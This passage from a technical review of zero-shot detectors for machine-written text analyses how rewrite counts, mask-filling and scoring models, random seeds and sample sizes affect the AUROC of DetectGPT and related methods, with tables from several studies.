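None of the main accuracy tables from 2023 and 2024 has error bars or results from repeated runs. Mitchell and colleagues give standard errors in one figure, on scoring with a different model, but they calculated them across the three datasets. Those errors therefore reflect how much the AUROC varies with the kind of text rather than between repeated runs.

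Bao and colleagues report results to four decimal places, which is more precision than 500 texts of each kind can support. The lead of about 0.10 over log-rank on news is large and appears in three papers' tables for the standard test. The 0.001 gap between DetectGPT and NPR on news is too small to rank the two methods.

Some newer work does measure uncertainty. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* gives 95% intervals from the bootstrap, which repeatedly samples the test documents with replacement and recalculates the result each time. The researchers drew 2,000 samples, each with 2,000 or 6,000 documents per class depending on the benchmark, and used the same documents for every detector. On all three benchmarks, the lower limit for their method, CPD, was above the upper limit for every competitor.

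These intervals account for the choice of test documents but keep each document's score fixed. They don't include the variation from generating new machine texts or, for a method like DetectGPT, new rewrites.

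## What repeated runs and larger samples of perturbations show

Chance affects a published DetectGPT result in three ways. The program draws the rewrites of each passage at random, the researchers test only a few hundred texts, and the source model could have continued the same openings differently. Using more rewrites per passage reduces only the noise in each passage's score. Measuring the other two effects requires testing more texts or new ones. Few studies of perturbation detectors report repeated runs of any kind.

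### Noise in one passage's score

The standard error of an average over k rewrites is their standard deviation divided by the square root of k. The machine text in the earlier worked example had a discrepancy of 0.136, and its rewrites had a standard deviation of 0.058. The table shows how often a new set of rewrites would give that text a discrepancy below the threshold of 0.1, so that it would be classified as human. These rates are based on the assumptions that 0.136 is the true value and that the errors follow a bell curve.

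| Rewrites | Standard error | Chance of falling below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.058 | 27% |
| 5 | 0.026 | 8% |
| 10 | 0.018 | 2.5% |
| 20 | 0.013 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 0.006 | Less than one in a billion |

Halving the error takes four times as many rewrites, so passages close to the threshold are still hard to classify reliably. A passage with a true discrepancy of 0.105 and the same spread would still fall below 0.1 in about 19% of runs with 100 rewrites. Reducing that to 1% would take more than 700 rewrites.

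Estimating the standard deviation from the rewrites adds further noise to the normalised score. The estimate is typically off by about 24% with ten rewrites and 7% with 100. With a single rewrite there is no spread to measure, and the code from Mitchell and colleagues sets the divisor to 1.

### How many rewrites are enough

Across a whole test set, this noise doesn't cancel out. Random errors make the human and machine scores overlap more, which pulls the AUROC towards 0.5. A simple model shows by how much. Suppose the true discrepancies of human and machine texts follow bell curves with the same standard deviation s and with means that differ by Δ, and suppose a single rewrite adds noise with variance τ². Then:

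AUROC = Φ(Δ / √(2(s² + τ²/k)))

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. If Δ is positive, the AUROC rises with k towards a ceiling that depends only on Δ and s.

Mitchell and colleagues plotted AUROC against the number of rewrites. Their script uses 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 rewrites, with 100 pairs of texts from each of the three main datasets and T5-large as the mask-filling model. Detection improved until about 100 rewrites and then levelled off. A hundred pairs per dataset are too few to establish small differences, but all the points on a curve use the same passages, so its overall shape is more reliable than the height of any one point.

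Su and colleagues report firmer numbers, averaged over six source models and three datasets. With T5-3B, DetectGPT's AUROC was 0.867 with 10 rewrites, 0.896 with 20, 0.914 with 50 and 0.921 with 100. Fitted to the results for 10 and 100 rewrites, the formula predicts 0.895 for 20 and 0.914 for 50, both within 0.001 of the measured values. It also predicts a ceiling of 0.928, so even unlimited rewrites would add less than 0.01 to the AUROC reached with 100.

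The effect on false accusations can be much larger. *Assaying on the Robustness of Zero-Shot Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2023) reports the share of human texts that each method wrongly flags when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of GPT-2's texts:

| Method | Code | News | Wikipedia | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 79% | 60% | 52% | 26% |
| Log-rank | 76% | 55% | 33% | 13% |
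| DetectGPT, 1 rewrite | 92% | 82% | 74% | 68% |
| DetectGPT, 10 rewrites | 49% | 36% | 27% | 16% |

With one rewrite, DetectGPT does worse than two simple scores, likelihood and log-rank, on all four kinds of text. With ten, it beats likelihood on all four and log-rank on all but stories. A comparison that gives DetectGPT only one or a few rewrites can therefore find that likelihood works better, the opposite of the result with ten.

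### When averaging can't help

If Δ is zero, the formula gives an AUROC of 0.5 however many rewrites the program makes. If Δ is negative, meaning that human texts have the larger discrepancies, more rewrites push the AUROC further below 0.5.

*Efficient Detection of LLM-generated Texts with a Bayesian Surrogate Model*, by Miao, Gao and colleagues, provides the data to check this. They ran DetectGPT on text from Llama 2 and from Vicuna, a chatbot based on Meta's Llama models, scoring with the source model and rewriting with T5-large. They count queries to the source model, and one query always goes to the original passage, so 200 queries cover 199 rewrites. The table shows five of their twelve combinations.

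| Queries | Vicuna-7B, news | Vicuna-13B, Wikipedia | Llama 2 7B, news | Llama 2 13B, Wikipedia | Llama 2 13B, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.850 | 0.671 | 0.550 | 0.482 | 0.480 |
| 3 | 0.893 | 0.686 | 0.588 | 0.444 | 0.431 |
| 4 | 0.904 | 0.712 | 0.594 | 0.463 | 0.473 |
| 10 | 0.927 | 0.740 | 0.614 | 0.426 | 0.421 |
| 20 | 0.932 | 0.731 | 0.644 | 0.432 | 0.420 |
| 50 | 0.950 | 0.743 | 0.674 | 0.461 | 0.422 |
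| 100 | 0.952 | 0.758 | 0.699 | 0.454 | 0.426 |
| 200 | 0.952 | 0.757 | 0.707 | 0.455 | 0.427 |

Noise is the main problem with Vicuna-7B's news articles. Their AUROC rises from 0.850 to 0.952 as the number of queries increases, with nearly all the gain in the first 50. The formula, fitted to only the first and last values, predicts the other six to within 0.014.

Llama 2 7B's news articles need more rewrites, because the noise is larger relative to the differences between passages. The AUROC is still rising slightly at 200 queries, but the fitted ceiling is only about 0.72, so more computation would not make this a good detector.

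On Wikipedia text from Llama 2 13B, the AUROC falls from 0.482 to 0.455. Averaging brings each passage's estimate closer to its true discrepancy but doesn't change that discrepancy. If human and machine passages have similar true values, even perfect estimates rank them no better than chance. If the human passages have slightly higher values, perfect estimates produce more wrong rankings than noisy ones, because noise moves the rankings closer to chance.

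The Llama-30B results in *Assaying on the Robustness of Zero-Shot Machine-Generated Text Detectors* show both directions more clearly. In three comparisons based on human-written stories, using ten rewrites instead of one raised the AUROC, for example from 0.663 to 0.754. In three based on human-written code, the AUROC started below 0.5 and fell further, for example from 0.369 to 0.294. All six results moved away from 0.5, as the formula predicts.

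A source model may still be detectable when one set-up finds no signal. Bao and colleagues measured 0.84 for DetectGPT on stories from Llama 2 13B, compared with the 0.427 in the table. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap of 0.41, which would be more than ten standard errors even with only 200 texts of each kind. The two teams used different mask-filling models, and their set-ups may have differed in other ways. Changing the set-up may therefore restore a signal that can't be recovered by adding more rewrites.

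### A surrogate that does too well

Miao and colleagues also tested their surrogate method, which uses a few scored rewrites to estimate the scores of the rest. It used four queries and beat DetectGPT, which used 200, in 11 of the 12 combinations. The exception was news from Vicuna-13B, where it scored 0.929 to DetectGPT's 0.935.

The results for Llama 2 13B are hard to explain as a reduction in noise:

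| Text | Surrogate, 2 queries | Surrogate, 3 queries | Surrogate, 4 queries | DetectGPT, 200 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.721 | 0.851 | 0.821 | 0.580 |
| Wikipedia | 0.707 | 0.770 | 0.757 | 0.455 |
| Stories | 0.619 | 0.893 | 0.900 | 0.427 |

Miao and colleagues present the surrogate as a way to estimate DetectGPT's discrepancy with fewer queries, and they expect the two methods to perform similarly when queries are plentiful. But an average over 199 rewrites has little noise. If the surrogate only estimated the same average more efficiently, its AUROC on stories should be close to DetectGPT's 0.43, not 0.90.

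The surrogate method probably measures something different when it has only a few queries. It chooses rewrites unlike those it has already scored. Miao and colleagues concluded from examples of GPT-2's text that these rewrites usually have much lower log probabilities than random ones, which makes the method's discrepancies larger than DetectGPT's. They also found that the method sometimes gives human texts scores that are far too high or too low.

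If the two methods converge, the surrogate's AUROC on Llama 2's stories would have to fall as the number of queries grows. The published results for Llama 2 stop at four queries, so they can't show whether this happens. They are good evidence that the surrogate can detect text that DetectGPT misses, but not good evidence that DetectGPT failed because it had too few rewrites.

### The limited number of test texts

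Even without noise in the individual scores, an AUROC from a few hundred texts is only an estimate. Hanley and McNeil published a widely used formula for its standard error in 1982. For an AUROC of A and n texts of each kind, it is:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n − 1)(Q₁ + Q₂ − 2A²)] / n²

Q₁ is the chance that two random machine texts both score higher than one random human text, which the formula approximates as A / (2 − A). Q₂ is the chance that one random machine text scores higher than two random human texts, which it approximates as 2A² / (1 + A). The table gives the resulting standard errors.

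| AUROC | 100 texts of each kind | 150 texts of each kind | 500 texts of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.041 | 0.033 | 0.018 |
| 0.85 | 0.028 | 0.022 | 0.012 |
| 0.95 | 0.016 | 0.013 | 0.007 |
| 0.99 | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.003 |

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so an AUROC of 0.85 from 150 texts of each kind is compatible with a true value from about 0.81 to 0.89.

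These standard errors help separate the strong results in the earlier tables from the weak ones. In a typical comparison on news, with 500 texts of each kind, DetectGPT scored 0.97 and log-rank 0.87, a lead of nearly eight standard errors even if the errors in the two estimates are independent. On GPT-3's news articles, with 150 texts of each kind, DetectGPT led likelihood by 0.84 to 0.76, or about 2.2 standard errors. Likelihood's lead of 0.01 on GPT-3's stories is no evidence that it is better.

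Treating the errors as independent is cautious because both detectors score the same texts. An unusually predictable human article tends to lower both AUROCs, so much of the error cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Researchers can measure the remaining error by resampling the texts and recalculating the difference each time.

The formula can also rule out chance as the explanation for a difference between papers. Bao and colleagues reported an average of 0.992 for DetectGPT on GPT-2's text, while *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection* reports 0.934. These averages are about six standard errors apart, which strengthens the case that the two teams ran the test differently.

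Recall at a low false-positive rate is much less certain than AUROC, because a handful of human texts determines the threshold. With 300 human texts and a 1% target, the threshold's true false-positive rate could easily be between 0.4% and 2.9%. This matters when recall changes quickly with the threshold. On Wikipedia text from Vicuna-7B, Miao and colleagues found that DetectGPT with ten queries detected 2.7% of machine texts at 1% false positives and 43.3% at 5%, although its AUROC was 0.871.

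### New texts from the same models

Another way to measure the role of chance is to generate new machine texts and repeat the comparison. Bao and colleagues did this when they reran DetectGPT as a baseline on the original five models and three datasets.

All 15 rerun results are within 0.03 of those in the DetectGPT paper, and the average gap is about 0.007. Some of that is rounding, since the original table has only two decimal places. The largest gap is on Wikipedia text from GPT-J, where DetectGPT's AUROC was 0.90 in the original and 0.874 in the rerun. If the two sets of texts were independent samples, this gap would be about 1.5 standard errors, which is not unusual for the largest of 15.

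The rerun is the best available evidence that DetectGPT's original results didn't depend on a lucky set of continuations. The rewrites were new as well, and the human passages can't all have been the same, since the original script used 312 pairs of texts for Wikipedia and Bao and colleagues used 500. The mask-filling model for GPT-NeoX also changed, from T5-11B to T5-3B. Despite these differences, the gaps between the original and rerun results are small.

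However, a single rerun can't show how much each source of chance contributes. It also covers only the five older models on which DetectGPT works well, and the stability seen there doesn't carry over to Llama 2.

### Three runs on GPT-2

Miao and colleagues repeated their main GPT-2 experiment three times and plotted the averages and variances for DetectGPT and their surrogate. They judged the variances minor compared with the means and didn't repeat the later experiments. They reported no variances for Llama 2 and Vicuna, whose results appear before the GPT-2 runs in the paper.

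This is useful evidence against the idea that random seeds cause most of the disagreement between papers, but the paper gives no numbers for the variances and doesn't specify which random choices changed between runs. Results would vary less between runs that made new rewrites of the same texts than between runs that also used new texts.

Three runs also give a poor estimate of variability. If three results have a standard deviation of 0.005, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.003 to 0.03. If it is near 0.03, chance could reverse many of the rankings in published tables.

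Comparing the variance with the mean is also a weak test. An AUROC that averages 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.03 has a variance of 0.0009, a thousandth of the mean, but that standard deviation is large compared with the typical differences between detectors. In a later experiment with T5-3B, the surrogate scored 0.897 and DetectGPT 0.860 with five queries, and 0.932 and 0.909 with ten. Judging these gaps of 0.037 and 0.023 requires knowing how much they vary between runs, but Miao and colleagues had stopped repeating runs by then.

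Even so, a rough calculation suggests that their conclusion is right for the rewrites. In the averages from Su and colleagues, the noise from a single rewrite has about seven times the variance of the true differences between passages. Averaging over 100 rewrites reduces noise to about 7% of the total variance in the scores. New rewrites of the same texts should then shift the AUROC by roughly a quarter of its standard error (the square root of 0.07 is 0.26), or about 0.003 for an AUROC of 0.85 with 500 texts of each kind. With ten rewrites, the shift would be about 0.008.

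Studies of other detectors report more repeated runs. *MAGE* (2023), a benchmark for detecting machine-written text, divided its data using five seeds and trained five classifiers on each division. It also trained five classifiers on one division, each with a different seed. The standard deviations were small, but they came from trained Longformer classifiers, so they don't measure the noise from rewriting.

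*TRACE* (2026), which detects unsafe output rather than machine authorship, shows that AUROC alone can make a detector look more stable than it is. On one dataset, the detector had an AUROC of 0.9753, with a standard deviation of only 0.0009 over three seeds. At a fixed threshold, it wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless texts, but that rate varied considerably between runs, with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points.

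### Fixed seeds

The code from Mitchell and colleagues uses fixed random seeds and has no option to change them, so a user who wants a different random draw has to edit the code. If two teams run the same script without editing it, their results therefore don't independently confirm each other.

Fixed seeds don't always reproduce the same texts either. By default, the program generates machine texts in batches of 50 and regenerates the whole batch if any text has fewer than 55 words. Changing the batch size, perhaps to fit a graphics processor with less memory, changes which random numbers go to which passage. For example, the script for GPT-NeoX uses batches of 20.

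Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, criticises using a single fixed seed to make results replicable. He notes that some software has produced different results from the same seed, especially on graphics processors. He also considers it risky to compare two systems by varying only their seeds, as some researchers recommend, because such runs cover only a small and biased part of the variation between possible versions of each system.

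In June 2021, Bethard searched a large archive of language-processing research and classified 85 articles by how they used random seeds. He found risky uses in 48 of them, of which 24 relied on a single fixed seed and 24 made comparisons that varied only the seed. He considers this a conservative estimate because the search missed articles that don't mention a seed.

His argument mainly concerns training, where the seed sets a neural network's starting values, and he excluded articles that used seeds only to select data. His advice to try several seeds and keep the best, as researchers do with other training settings, would be harmful for DetectGPT. DetectGPT involves no training, so a seed that gives a higher AUROC has produced a luckier set of texts or rewrites, not a better detector. Reporting the best of ten seeds would exaggerate the method's accuracy.

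Bethard's advice on comparisons applies more directly to DetectGPT. He suggests drawing bootstrap samples from the test set, as Tang and colleagues later did. This accounts for the error from having a limited number of texts, which changing only the random seeds for the rewrites would miss.

### What a sound report of variance would contain

A report of repeated runs has to specify which random choices changed. *TRACE* does this well, explaining that its extra seeds changed the data split and the detector's training but kept one earlier component fixed, so its standard deviations don't cover the whole procedure. For DetectGPT, the corresponding choices are the human passages, their machine continuations, the masked words and the words that replace them.

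The released program stores the log probability of every rewrite, so a researcher with 100 rewrites per passage can measure the noise from rewriting by resampling them and recalculating the AUROC, without running a model again. The researcher can also use these values to check whether results are still improving between 50 and 100 rewrites.

Testing the other choices requires new data. Generating several continuations of each opening shows how much the result depends on the source model's random sampling, and choosing new human passages shows how much it depends on the articles. Resampling should keep each human text paired with the machine text that shares its opening, because their scores may be related.

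The most useful confidence interval is for the difference in performance between DetectGPT and a simple baseline on the same texts, since separate intervals can overlap even when one method is reliably better. A report meant for schools or publishers also needs an interval for recall at a low false-positive rate that accounts for uncertainty in the threshold. These intervals should include results from every random seed, not only the best one.

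Running DetectGPT ten times on the news test with five models would take about nine days on one A100 processor, at the speed that Bao and colleagues measured. The exact version of Fast-DetectGPT could do the same work in less than 40 minutes, but it doesn't rewrite the text, so repeats aren't needed to measure noise from rewriting.

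## How the choice of perturbations and models changes results

Changing DetectGPT's settings can move its AUROC by 0.1 or more, while generating new rewrites of the same passages should move it by less than 0.01, provided there are at least ten rewrites per passage. The clearest evidence comes from experiments that change one setting at a time.

### How much to mask

Mitchell and colleagues did little testing to choose DetectGPT's standard masking settings. They took the 15% masking rate from BERT, an earlier language model trained to fill in blanks, and didn't tune it. In a small test, they found that masking two-word spans worked better than masking spans of five or ten words, but they gave no scores, so the size of the difference is unknown.

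Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller Language Models are Better Zero-shot Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, tested masking rates of 1%, 2%, 15%, 50% and 90%, with each model scoring its own text. They masked one continuous stretch instead of scattered two-word spans. Detection improved fairly steadily as the rate fell from 90% to 2%, then got worse at 1%. In a 150-word passage, 1% is only one or two words, and they suggest that some rewrites at that rate were identical to the original because nothing forces the mask-filling model to choose new words.

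The masking rate also changes the scale of the discrepancy. The plotted values stay below about 0.03 at a 2% rate, but range from about 0.02 to 0.16 at 15% and from about 0.6 to 2 at 90%. The rough threshold of 0.1 therefore suits only rates near 15%. At 2% it would probably classify almost every passage as human-written, and at 90% almost every passage as machine-written.

### The mask-filling model

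In tests on 200 Wikipedia passages, Mitchell's team found that a larger T5 worked better for source models of every size they tried. With random replacement words, the gap between human and machine texts shrank but didn't disappear.

Su and colleagues measured the effect of the perturbation model's size more precisely by running DetectGPT and their own log-rank version, NPR, with T5-large (770 million parameters) and T5-3B. The table shows AUROCs averaged over six source models and three datasets.

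| Method and mask-filling model | 10 rewrites | 20 rewrites | 50 rewrites | 100 rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DetectGPT, T5-large | 0.779 | 0.811 | 0.839 | 0.845 |
| DetectGPT, T5-3B | 0.867 | 0.896 | 0.914 | 0.921 |
| NPR, T5-large | 0.867 | 0.880 | 0.887 | 0.889 |
| NPR, T5-3B | 0.914 | 0.924 | 0.930 | 0.932 |

For both methods, ten rewrites from T5-3B beat 100 from T5-large. Fitting the earlier noise formula to DetectGPT's T5-large results for 10 and 100 rewrites gives a ceiling of about 0.86, below what T5-3B achieves with ten, so more rewrites can't close the gap. T5-3B also reaches a given accuracy faster. It took 0.10 seconds per rewrite against 0.08 for T5-large, so ten rewrites from T5-3B take about one second and 100 from T5-large take eight. The main obstacle to using T5-3B is the memory it needs.

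With the released program's defaults, T5-large and ten rewrites, DetectGPT averages 0.78, compared with 0.92 for T5-3B and 100 rewrites. Using T5-large lowers the average by only about 0.08, so the choice of T5 probably doesn't explain the gap of 0.41 on Llama 2's stories between the results of Miao and colleagues, who used T5-large, and those of Bao and colleagues.

NPR depends less on the mask-filling model than DetectGPT does, losing 0.04 on average with T5-large compared with DetectGPT's 0.08. One likely reason is that part of NPR's signal comes from the log-rank baseline, which doesn't involve T5. With T5-large, NPR needs only ten rewrites to beat DetectGPT with 100, by 0.867 to 0.845. With T5-3B, NPR with ten rewrites scores slightly lower than DetectGPT with 100, at 0.914 against 0.921, and needs 20 to match it.

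The smaller versions of T5 are a poor choice for generating perturbations. With T5-small or T5-base, NPR did worse using 50 to 100 rewrites than LRR, which needs none. Based on their own tests with T5-small, Mireshghallah and colleagues suggest that its clumsy fillings make both human and machine text much less probable, so both get large discrepancies and are harder to tell apart.

### Passage length

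Mireshghallah and colleagues tested four OPT models scoring their own Wikipedia-style text. They found that detection improved as passages grew from 10 tokens to 200, but only slightly after 75 to 100 tokens.

DetectGPT doesn't always follow this pattern. Mitchell and colleagues sorted their passages into three equal groups by length and found that the effect of length varied with the dataset and the source model. Where longer passages did worse, they suspected that T5 loses track of the gaps when it has 20 or more to fill at once. Under the rule in their code, a passage reaches 20 gaps at 267 words, and a 1,000-word essay would have 75. They suggest filling the gaps in several rounds, with fewer in each.

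Bao and colleagues found a similar decline on stories by GPT-4, but too many gaps can't explain it. DetectGPT's AUROC rose at first as they lengthened the passages, then fell beyond 90 words, and the standard settings make only six gaps in a 90-word passage. Chance may have contributed, because the test had 150 stories of each kind and DetectGPT's AUROC on the full stories was only 0.62. Fast-DetectGPT, which fills no gaps, improved steadily with length.

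### Scoring with a different model

Mitchell and colleagues tested the black-box setting by having GPT-2, GPT-Neo 2.7B and GPT-J each score text from all three models. They used 200 samples from each of the three main datasets. DetectGPT did best when a model scored its own text. Averaged over the three sources, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo were better scorers than GPT-J, the largest of the three.

Bao and colleagues ran a larger version with five source models. DetectGPT averaged 0.955 when each model scored its own text and 0.874 when GPT-Neo 2.7B scored everything. This difference understates how much worse DetectGPT does without the source model, because GPT-Neo is one of the five sources and its result is the same in both averages. The table therefore averages only the other four: GPT-2, OPT-2.7B, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX.

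| Text | DetectGPT, source model scores | DetectGPT, GPT-Neo scores | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.963 | 0.889 | −0.074 |
| Wikipedia | 0.908 | 0.763 | −0.146 |
| Stories | 0.976 | 0.890 | −0.087 |
| Average | 0.949 | 0.847 | −0.102 |

Some individual losses are much larger. On Wikipedia text, DetectGPT's performance fell from 0.991 to 0.738 for GPT-2 and, in a supplementary test, from 0.951 to 0.636 for BLOOM, a multilingual model. The researchers suspect that detection gets worse when the source and scoring models have little training data in common.

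Fast-DetectGPT, with its usual black-box pair of GPT-J and GPT-Neo, lost only 0.027 on average over the same four models. However, its results depend on the sampling model. On GPT-J's Wikipedia text, it scored 0.985 when GPT-J did both the sampling and the scoring, but 0.879 when GPT-2 did the sampling.

Scoring text with a model other than the one that wrote it seems to hurt DetectGPT more than it hurts the likelihood baseline. On text from GPT-3, likelihood averaged 0.76 with GPT-3's own probabilities and 0.75 with GPT-Neo's, while DetectGPT fell from 0.85 to 0.78. This cut DetectGPT's lead from 0.09 to about 0.03. The comparison is approximate because the scores using GPT-3's probabilities came from the DetectGPT paper rather than from a new run on the same texts.

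### Why a smaller scoring model can work better

Mireshghallah and colleagues made the widest comparison of scoring models for the perturbation test, using 23 scorers with 70 million to 6.7 billion parameters on text from 16 source models, including GPT-4. The source models generated this text by continuing the first 20 tokens of Wikipedia paragraphs and stories. The table shows AUROCs for four scorers from the OPT family, which differ mainly in size.

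| Source of the text | OPT-125M scores | OPT-350M scores | OPT-1.3B scores | OPT-6.7B scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| ChatGPT | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| GPT-3 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| OPT-125M | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Average of all 16 sources | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.54 |

The smallest OPT model is the best scorer on average, and the largest performs close to chance. The researchers' explanation is that a large model fits human writing closely and gives it a high probability, so machine text stands out less. They also found that models generally give high probabilities and discrepancies to text from models of their own size or larger, but not to text from smaller ones. A very small scorer therefore works on text from almost any source. When OPT-6.7B scores text from OPT-125M, the human texts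 have larger discrepancies than the machine texts, and the AUROC falls to 0.33.

The researchers also tested versions of Pythia, a family of open models, saved at six points during training. The finished version was consistently the worst scorer, and an intermediate one was the best. This fits the idea that matching human text closely makes a model a worse scorer, but it doesn't rule out other explanations.

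The averages in the last row overstate how much a small scorer helps someone checking text from a modern chatbot. Thirteen of the 16 source models have fewer than seven billion parameters, and large scorers did worst on text from the smallest sources. OPT-125M leads OPT-6.7B by an average of 0.38 across all the sources, but by only 0.17 on GPT-4, ChatGPT and GPT-3.

The size of the scorer made almost no difference to the likelihood baseline on text from these three models. On GPT-4's text, the baseline scored 0.94 with both OPT-125M and OPT-6.7B. DetectGPT reached 0.90 with its better scorer, so a small scorer reduced its disadvantage on this text but did not remove it.

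A model's size alone isn't a reliable guide to how well it will work either. When Bao and colleagues used DetectGPT on GPT-3's text, it averaged 0.76 with GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters), 0.78 with GPT-Neo (2.7 billion) and 0.75 with GPT-J (six billion).

### Fast-DetectGPT with newer scoring models

Newer scoring models don't necessarily give better results. *SPADE* (Jiang, Schwab and Li, 2026) proposes a trained detector and compares it with existing methods, including Fast-DetectGPT and the likelihood baseline, using three sets of models. Fast-DetectGPT used a base model and its instruction-tuned version, which was trained further to follow requests, while the likelihood baseline used only the base model. The test texts came from EvoBench, a benchmark that covers successive versions of several model families, and from the instruction-tuned models in RAID. The table gives AUROCs.

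| Models used for scoring | EvoBench: Fast-DetectGPT | EvoBench: likelihood | RAID: Fast-DetectGPT | RAID: likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B (2023) | 0.821 | 0.720 | 0.852 | 0.751 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 0.864 | 0.754 | 0.869 | 0.749 |
| Qwen3 8B (2025) | 0.736 | 0.820 | 0.670 | 0.781 |

With Falcon or Llama, Fast-DetectGPT scores at least 0.10 higher than likelihood on both EvoBench and RAID. With Qwen3, the newest of the three models, likelihood scores higher by 0.08 on EvoBench and 0.11 on RAID. A test with only one of these models therefore can't show whether correcting for expected likelihood improves detection in general.

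Which detector does better can also depend on the measure. On RAID, likelihood had a higher AUROC than Fast-DetectGPT with Qwen3, but at a 5% false-positive rate it detected only 8% of the machine texts, while Fast-DetectGPT detected 25%. On EvoBench, likelihood had both the higher AUROC and the higher recall (49% to 30%).

Jiang and colleagues suggest that Qwen3's training for both reasoning and instruction-following may have altered the probabilities that these methods rely on, but they didn't test this directly. The three models are close in size, so parameter count can't explain the difference. Each result comes from a single run, but randomness in Fast-DetectGPT's scoring has far too little effect to explain the 0.20 gap in its AUROC between Qwen3 and Llama on RAID.

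### Edited text

People often revise what a chatbot writes before they use it. Mitchell and colleagues simulated this by replacing five-word spans of machine-written news articles with text generated by T5-3B. DetectGPT's AUROC stayed above 0.8 even with nearly a quarter of the text replaced, and it was the most accurate method at every level of editing.

This test only roughly imitates human editing, because the same model made both the edits and the perturbations. Replacing one T5 filling with another should change a passage's probability only slightly on average. The edited spans would therefore weaken the signal roughly in proportion to their length, which fits the gradual decline. A person might instead rewrite the most machine-like sentences or reorganise the whole passage.

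DetectGPT did much worse when Bao and colleagues made edits throughout ChatGPT's news articles, stories and biomedical answers. They either reworded each sentence separately with a paraphrasing model or swapped two neighbouring words in every sentence of more than 20 words. All three detection methods used GPT-Neo 2.7B for scoring.

| Method | Original text | Paraphrased | Words swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
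| Likelihood | 0.936 | 0.808 | 0.813 |
| DetectGPT | 0.822 | 0.510 | 0.514 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.962 | 0.867 | 0.857 |

Both edits reduced DetectGPT to chance level, while the AUROC of the likelihood method fell by about 0.13. On news articles with swapped words, DetectGPT's AUROC was 0.34, so it usually ranked the human article as more machine-like than the machine-written one. This is probably because a swap puts an error into the machine text, and T5 removes the error whenever it replaces the words at that spot. Many rewrites are then more probable than the passage itself, which lowers the discrepancy.

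### The size of each effect

The table shows these effects alongside the run-to-run figures from the previous section. Each row is for DetectGPT or the same perturbation test unless it lists another method.

| What changes | Effect on AUROC | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New rewrites of the same texts, 100 per passage | About 0.003 either way | Estimate based on Su and colleagues |
| New machine texts and new rewrites | 0.007 on average, 0.03 at most | Bao and colleagues against Mitchell and colleagues |
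| Dividing the discrepancy by its standard deviation | +0.02 | Mitchell and colleagues, Bao and colleagues |
| 100 rewrites instead of 10, with T5-3B | +0.05 | Su and colleagues |
| T5-3B instead of T5-large, with 100 rewrites | +0.08 | Su and colleagues |
| GPT-Neo as scorer instead of the source model | −0.10 on average | Bao and colleagues |
| OPT-125M as scorer instead of OPT-6.7B, on GPT-4's text | +0.19 | Mireshghallah and colleagues |
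| Llama 3.1 instead of Qwen3 in Fast-DetectGPT, on RAID | +0.20 | Jiang and colleagues |
| Paraphrasing ChatGPT's text | −0.31 | Bao and colleagues |

Changing either the scoring model or the mask-filling model affects results at least ten times as much as generating a new set of rewrites. The effects don't simply add up, because they were measured on different texts and because a detector that already scores 0.99 has little room to improve.

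### What to match before comparing two results

Two papers can both run DetectGPT correctly and still disagree about which model's text is harder to detect. With GPT-Neo 2.7B as the scorer, Bao and colleagues measured 0.82 on ChatGPT's text and 0.62 on GPT-4's, so GPT-4's text seems much harder to detect. Mireshghallah and colleagues used the same scorer but measured 0.72 for ChatGPT and 0.76 for GPT-4, which makes GPT-4's text seem slightly easier.

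Random seeds are unlikely to explain gaps this large, and the experiments differ in several other ways. Bao's team asked the chatbots to act as professional writers of news, fiction or technical answers, at a temperature of 0.8. Mireshghallah's team gave them the first 20 tokens of a Wikipedia paragraph or a story to continue. Without a test that changes these conditions one at a time, we can't tell which one reversed the order.

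A difference between two DetectGPT results is informative about the method only if these settings match:

- the source model and its version, the prompt, the temperature and any cut-off on the tokens it could choose
- the kind of human text, its length, and whether anyone edited the machine text
- the scoring model, including whether it is a base or an instruction-tuned version
- the mask-filling model, and how the program samples from it
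- the share of words masked, the length of each span, and whether T5 fills all the gaps at once
- the number of rewrites per passage
- the formula, meaning the plain or the normalised discrepancy, calculated per token or for the whole text
- the measure, AUROC or recall at a stated false-positive rate, and the datasets that go into any average

Fast-DetectGPT's results depend on which model supplies the alternative tokens, much as DetectGPT's depend on the masking settings. A comparison between DetectGPT and a simple baseline is easier to trust when both score the same texts with the same model than when the results come from different papers.

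## Results on newer models and in independent benchmarks

Chatbots such as ChatGPT were further trained to follow instructions, unlike the source models in the main white-box tests. Tests on chatbot text usually use the black-box setting, with an open model scoring the text.

### ChatGPT and GPT-4

Bao and colleagues had ChatGPT and GPT-4 each write 150 news articles, 150 stories and 150 biomedical answers, at a temperature of 0.8. Every method used GPT-Neo 2.7B to score the texts, and DetectGPT and NPR also used T5-11B, the largest T5 model, to rewrite them. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the three kinds of text.

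| Method | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.936 | 0.821 | 0.879 |
| Log-rank | 0.931 | 0.809 | 0.870 |
| LRR | 0.852 | 0.710 | 0.781 |
| DetectGPT | 0.822 | 0.623 | 0.723 |
| NPR | 0.787 | 0.591 | 0.689 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.962 | 0.906 | 0.934 |

The first five methods rank in the reverse order of their white-box averages in the same paper, where NPR was the best of the five and likelihood the worst. Likelihood beat DetectGPT in all six combinations of model and text. On GPT-4's news articles, likelihood scored 0.80 and DetectGPT 0.57. That gap is more than five standard errors by the Hanley–McNeil formula, so chance can't explain it.

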